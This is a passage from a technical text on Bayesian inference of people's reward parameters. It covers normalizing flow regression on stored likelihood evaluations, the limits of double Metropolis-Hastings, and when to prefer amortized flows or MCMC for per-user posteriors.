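For whole trajectories, double Metropolis-Hastings can cancel the Z(θ) in the acceptance probability, but it works poorly with long jumps. A trajectory simulated at a distant θ′ gives a very noisy estimate of the ratio between the two normalizing functions, so the sampler would reject many good proposals.

### Reusing stored evaluations

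Searching for the single best reward leaves behind a list of values θₙ and their log posterior densities yₙ, each known up to the same constant. If every evaluation required planning, discarding the list is wasteful. *Normalizing Flow Regression for Bayesian Inference with Offline Likelihood Evaluations* fits a flow directly to such a list by choosing φ and a number C so that

log q(θₙ) + C ≈ yₙ

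for all n. Here C estimates the log of the posterior's normalizing constant. The fit requires no new evaluations of the likelihood, and its result is a distribution that one can sample at once. Other ways of fitting a surface to the same list usually need MCMC or variational inference afterwards.

Ordinary least squares would fit badly because log densities have no lower limit. An error of 10 at a log density of −1,000 is irrelevant to the posterior, yet it would outweigh an error of 1 near the peak. The method therefore tolerates larger errors where the density is lower. Where the log density is below a threshold, the method requires only that the flow's prediction also be below it.

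The list also leaves C uncertain. The flow could move most of its probability to a region without evaluations and raise C to compensate, much as the mass of the flows trained on rankings could diverge. A prior keeps the flow close to a Gaussian fitted to the best points unless the data clearly favour another shape. The training target starts as that Gaussian and gradually shifts to the stored values.

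The method matched or outperformed existing ones on artificial problems and on applications in neuroscience and biology. In reward learning, it would suit inference about a single person, with a few reward weights and a likelihood that takes minutes to evaluate. It accepts evaluations with known noise, so it could use estimates of log Z(θ) with their standard errors, but it would not correct their bias. It cannot find a peak that the original search never visited.

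### The best case for each

A flow has its clearest advantage when thousands of people do the same task, a simulator describes them well, no likelihood is available and each person needs an answer immediately. The touchscreen typists came close to this case. If the posterior has a single, nearly symmetric peak, the advantage may come from amortization rather than from the flow, since an amortized Gaussian may be just as fast and easier to train. The flow itself helps when people's behaviour leaves a posterior with a curved ridge or several separate peaks, which a Gaussian cannot represent.

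MCMC is most attractive when only one person's posterior is needed, the likelihood is tractable, the task may soon change, and the decision is important enough to justify hours of computing. However, its guarantee of convergence applies only to an infinitely long run. A sampler that takes small steps may stay in one peak for its entire run, and several chains may give similar results only because they all started near that peak. Starting them from widely different values of θ makes this failure easier to detect. Researchers can also quickly test an amortized flow's calibration on thousands of simulated people, which would take days with MCMC at five minutes per person.

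With 1,000 users, it is practical to use both a flow and MCMC. Running MCMC for everyone would take 83 hours at five minutes per person. Training the flow for 10 hours and then running MCMC for 20 randomly chosen users would take less than 12 hours, and would show how much the two posteriors differ for real people.
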